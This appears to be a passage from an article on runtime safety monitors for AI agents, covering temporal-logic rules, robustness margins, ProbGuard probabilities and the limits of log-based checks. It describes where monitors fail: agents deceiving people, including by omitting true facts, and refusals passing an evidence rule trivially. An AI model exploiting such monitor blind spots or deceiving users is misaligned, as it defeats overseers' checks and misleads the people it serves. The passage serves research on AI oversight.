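The violations are still useful as feedback. When a program showed Claude Opus 4.7 where its actions had broken a rule and let it try again, the share of safe trajectories rose by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points when the feedback came from a language model acting as judge. The judge had passed or misdiagnosed nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe trajectories.

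SENTINEL's verdicts are true or false even when a rule contains a distance, as the candle rule does. Signal temporal logic (STL) could measure how close the candle came to the towel, and Zhan and colleagues list it as a future extension. They also leave out deadlines because the simulators don't keep time accurately enough. The rule that an oven must eventually be turned off is therefore satisfied even if the oven stays on for ten hours first.

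### What could replace metres?

The lack of numbers is a more fundamental problem for tool calls. An agent either deleted a file or didn't, so the usual minimum and maximum rules can only show whether a constraint was met. Deleting report1.txt instead of report2.txt isn't a near miss, even though the names differ by only one character.

The original definition of robustness, the distance to the nearest trajectory that breaks the rule, doesn't help much either. If distance is the number of calls that would have to change, almost every safe log is one call away from a violation, because adding a single forbidden deletion is enough. An agent that has worked carefully for a week therefore gets the same score as one that has just started.

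Elkoussy and Perez instead use distance to reward an agent during training for staying close to a correct log. Using the right tool with the wrong details adds 0.5 to the distance, while an extra call adds 1, so paying the wrong person would add less than making an unnecessary search. They also score the weighted share of rules kept, from 0 to 1. This score tracks improvement during training, but neither it nor the distance is a safety margin. With ten equally weighted rules, an agent that breaks only the rule against wiping a database scores 0.9.

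Money is a better substitute. Under "always (spent today ≤ 500)", an agent that has spent 480 has a margin of 20, meaning it can spend exactly 20 more today without breaking the rule. The monitor needs a running total, like the one for blood glucose. But the margin doesn't depend on who received the money, so it suits budget limits better than constraints against fraud.

Counts also work for limits on repeated actions. An example rule from Kekatos and colleagues forbids operating a device three or more times in six hours, so an agent that has operated it once in that period can do so only once more. Choosing what to count is difficult. One call can delete a single file or a whole folder, so a limit on files lost protects more than a limit on delete calls.

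Timed operators can express limits on delays directly, because delays are measured in units of time. If consent to share data lasts 24 hours, sharing it after 12 hours leaves a margin of 12 hours, and sharing it after 48 misses the limit by 24. It is less clear whether sharing after 1 hour is safer than sharing after 12, since the person may have changed their mind in either case. The logs also have to record the time, which they don't in any of the three collections Kekatos and colleagues used to test their general rules.

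Wang, Poskitt and colleagues prefer estimated probabilities to STL scores that mix speeds with distances, because probabilities can be compared across rules. ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It uses 30 recorded runs of a task to estimate how often each situation leads to each of the others, and from that, how likely the robot is to stay safe. The estimate can be badly wrong if the facts leave out something important or the runs contain no accidents.

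The threshold is also hard to set. In driving tests, intervening when the probability of staying safe fell below 30 per cent caused no false alarms, but raising the threshold to 50 per cent flagged three quarters of the safe scenarios. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues haven't tested ProbGuard on digital tools, where one rare call can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones.

*Confidence over Time* (2026) applies STL to another kind of estimate, a language model's confidence at each step of its reasoning. These confidence values form a proper signal with a robustness score, but a model that is confidently wrong can score well.

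Distances between embeddings are the weakest substitute for tool calls. They have no physical unit, as the robot experiments showed, and the embedding of "delete the backup" may be close to that of "don't delete the backup". A true-or-false verdict is probably right for permissions. Numbers are useful where the rule is about an amount, a count or a time.

### Harm through speech

Kekatos and colleagues also ran their general rules on 571 labelled records of agents' behaviour. The rules flagged 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones, so they barely separated the two. Most of the harm was in what the agents said, such as misinformation, unsafe advice or private details. A log records that an agent sent a message, but the order of calls doesn't show whether the message was harmful.

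A rule against harmful advice still lacks a predicate for whether advice is harmful, and often one can't be defined on the text alone. "You can stop taking the tablets after a week" is good advice for one patient and dangerous for another. To distinguish the two cases, a monitor needs information about which tablets the patient takes, what they already believe and whether they are likely to follow the advice.

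Deception is harder still. Under a common definition, an agent deceives someone if it tries to make them believe something it doesn't believe itself. A formula for this would need predicates for the agent's beliefs and intentions, which a log of calls doesn't contain. Checking whether the deception would succeed also requires a world model that predicts how each message changes the listener's beliefs. An agent can also mislead someone with true statements by leaving out the important one, so checking for false sentences isn't enough.

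Designers can fall back on rules about how the agent arrives at its answer. For example, a rule could require a medical agent to check a patient's other medicines before recommending a drug. A monitor can enforce this ordering rule in the same way as the backup rule. The rule prevents some careless advice, but the agent can still check the medicines and then ignore the result.

Elkoussy and Perez tested a rule that every file name, identifier and number in an agent's answer about a software project must appear in something the agent's tools had returned. Refusals satisfy the rule trivially because they contain no such items, and they accounted for most of the improvement from telling the larger models to rely on evidence. The rule can also accept an answer that names the right file but describes it wrongly. It accepted 20.9 per cent of answers, while a language-model judge found only 6.4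 per cent fully supported by the log.

The rule also rejected many correct answers. About half of the answers from the largest model tested were right but relied on memory instead of evidence from the tools. A rule like this can catch some invented facts by checking where the words came from, but it doesn't measure harm, which depends on what the listener does with the words.
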